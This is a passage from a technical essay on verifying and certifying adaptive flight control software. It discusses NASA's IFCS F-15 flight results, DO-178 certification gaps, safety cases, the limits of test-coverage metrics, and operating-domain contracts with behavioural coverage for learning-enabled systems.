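It is therefore useful to ask which assumptions a new method does not share with the others. Belcastro proposes comparing results from analysis, simulation and flight, and stating which interactions the models neglect. Certification would also need an estimate of how far to trust conclusions about conditions that no test fully reproduced. Belcastro notes that methods for making this estimate still had to be developed.

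A safety case is one way to organise the evidence. This document identifies the hazards, explains how the developer controls each one, and describes how the organisation will keep those controls in place. Jacklin notes that Europe's nuclear industry and offshore oil installations in Australia use safety cases. Jacklin asks whether following every best practice proves that a system is safe, but adds that a system could also satisfy DO-178B and still be unsafe.

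### The position ten years later

*Verification and Validation Challenges for Adaptive Flight Control of Complex Autonomous Systems* (Nguyen, 2018) still listed five gaps from Jacklin's 2008 paper: design requirements, stability proofs, benchmark simulations, in-flight monitoring and a certification plan. Nguyen also found that DO-178C did not address adaptive flight control and that the authorities had not yet certified any such software for commercial airspace.

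NASA researchers had made some progress on measurement in 2009, when they proposed initial definitions for stability margin, performance during a transient, steady-state error and limits on control. Nguyen argued that simulations and flight tests still had to validate these measures and that practising engineers had to accept them. Without a standard simulation, it was also difficult to compare two adaptive controllers or to tell whether a developer's own simulator was good enough.

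DO-178C requires a complete set of requirements, and Nguyen's attempt to outline one shows how large it would be. The outline covers turbulence, buffeting, air data errors, delays, structural limits, changes in the aircraft's dynamics, bad sensor signals and the pilot's interaction with the controller. Nguyen's example of that interaction is the pilot-induced oscillations in the IFCS flights.

Monitoring a controller in flight can reduce the dependence on testing, since no set of simulations covers everything. Nguyen cautions that engineers have to know what to monitor. Staff in the IFCS control room had the same difficulty with their plots of the weights.

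Nguyen also recommended using as few adaptive parameters as possible, the direction NASA had already taken on the F/A-18. Jacklin had described the trade-off, in which narrower requirements are easier to verify because the controller does less. This may be worthwhile for an airliner, since a controller that handles one common kind of failure, and that engineers can test properly, could save more lives than a general one that no authority will approve.

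### What a full score would mean

A reviewer of a test plan can ask for several coverage figures. The table below assumes that the plan scores 100 per cent on each and that every test passed.

| Coverage of | What a full score shows | What it does not show |
|---|---|---|
| Code | The tests ran every statement and branch, and every condition affected its decision | That the program works with weights the tests did not produce |
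| Flight envelope | The controller works at every chosen speed, altitude and load factor | That it works between those points or outside the limits |
| Failures | It copes with every failure on the list | That it copes with other damage, or with two failures at once |
| Fault timing | The aircraft survives the injected fault at every chosen moment | That it survives a slower fault or one of another kind |
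| Parameter combinations | Every combination of the chosen size is present in the tests | That no failure needs more parameters or a narrower range of values |
| Pilot tasks | The chosen pilots can fly every listed task | That other pilots can, or that these pilots can when surprised |

The F-15 flights show how much leaving out one task can matter, even when the list of pilot tasks is short. With the stabilator locked at trim and the network on, Pilot B rated the tendency to oscillate on a scale where 1 means none. The ratings were 2 in pitch and 4 in roll for formation flying, but 5 in pitch and 1 in roll for tracking a target at 3 g. A team that had tested only one of these tasks would have concluded that the problem was in roll or in pitch, depending on which task it chose.

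What the network learned before the test also changed the results, but none of the six rows covers it. Before some target-tracking runs, pilots flew pitch doublets to make the network learn. With the stabilator at −4 degrees, Pilot A's rating for precise tracking improved from 5 to 3 after this training, but at −2 degrees, Bomben and colleagues report that the rating for moving onto the target worsened from 3 to 5. A reviewer should therefore ask for a list of earlier manoeuvres and, as a seventh figure, the share of them that the tests included.

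### Covering the operating domain and the behaviour

Engineers working on other learning systems often begin by defining an operating domain, meaning all the conditions in which a system is supposed to work. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes writing this domain into a contract for each learning component. The contract states the component's assumptions, such as good sensor data and a maximum delay, and the requirements its output should meet when those assumptions hold. If an assumption fails, the component should report that its status is unknown or degraded instead of passing on a doubtful result.

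For the F-15, the operating domain would combine the table of envelope limits, the menu of failures and the permitted delay between computers. Writing these down in one place would make untested regions easy to find. But adaptive control is meant to help when the aircraft no longer matches anyone's assumptions, so a contract that excludes unforeseen damage is easy to test but leaves out the main reason for having the network. If the contract includes such damage, it has no clear boundary, and nobody can calculate what share of it the tests have covered.

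Zheng and colleagues write mainly about foundation models, the very large networks behind chatbots and some new robots, in systems such as cars and drones. But their safety design is close to that of the IFCS. A monitor watches the learning controller, and a simpler controller that engineers have verified takes over when necessary. This design has the same weak point after damage as the IFCS.

They also argue that testing based on accuracy, varied inputs or neuron coverage gives only limited evidence about the safety of a whole system. Their research agenda includes behavioural coverage, in which testers count what the whole system does. A behavioural list for the F-15 might have these entries:

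- the aircraft settles within three seconds of the failure
- it settles, but still rolls when the pilot pitches
- a weight reaches its limit
- the pilot and aircraft oscillate together
- the network disconnects while the pilot still needs it.

Testers would then try to produce each behaviour with each available failure. Two runs with the same failure would count separately if one settled and the other oscillated, a difference that failure coverage misses. A full score might be neither possible nor desirable, since a good controller should never produce some of these behaviours, but a serious, recorded attempt to produce them would still be useful evidence.

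The list can contain only behaviours that somebody has thought of. This limits a list of behaviours less than a list of faults, because a tester can look for a behaviour without knowing what might cause it. Before the 2006 flights, probably nobody would have listed the fault "a pitch weight distorts the roll response", but the behaviour "the pilot and aircraft oscillate in roll" would have been an obvious entry.
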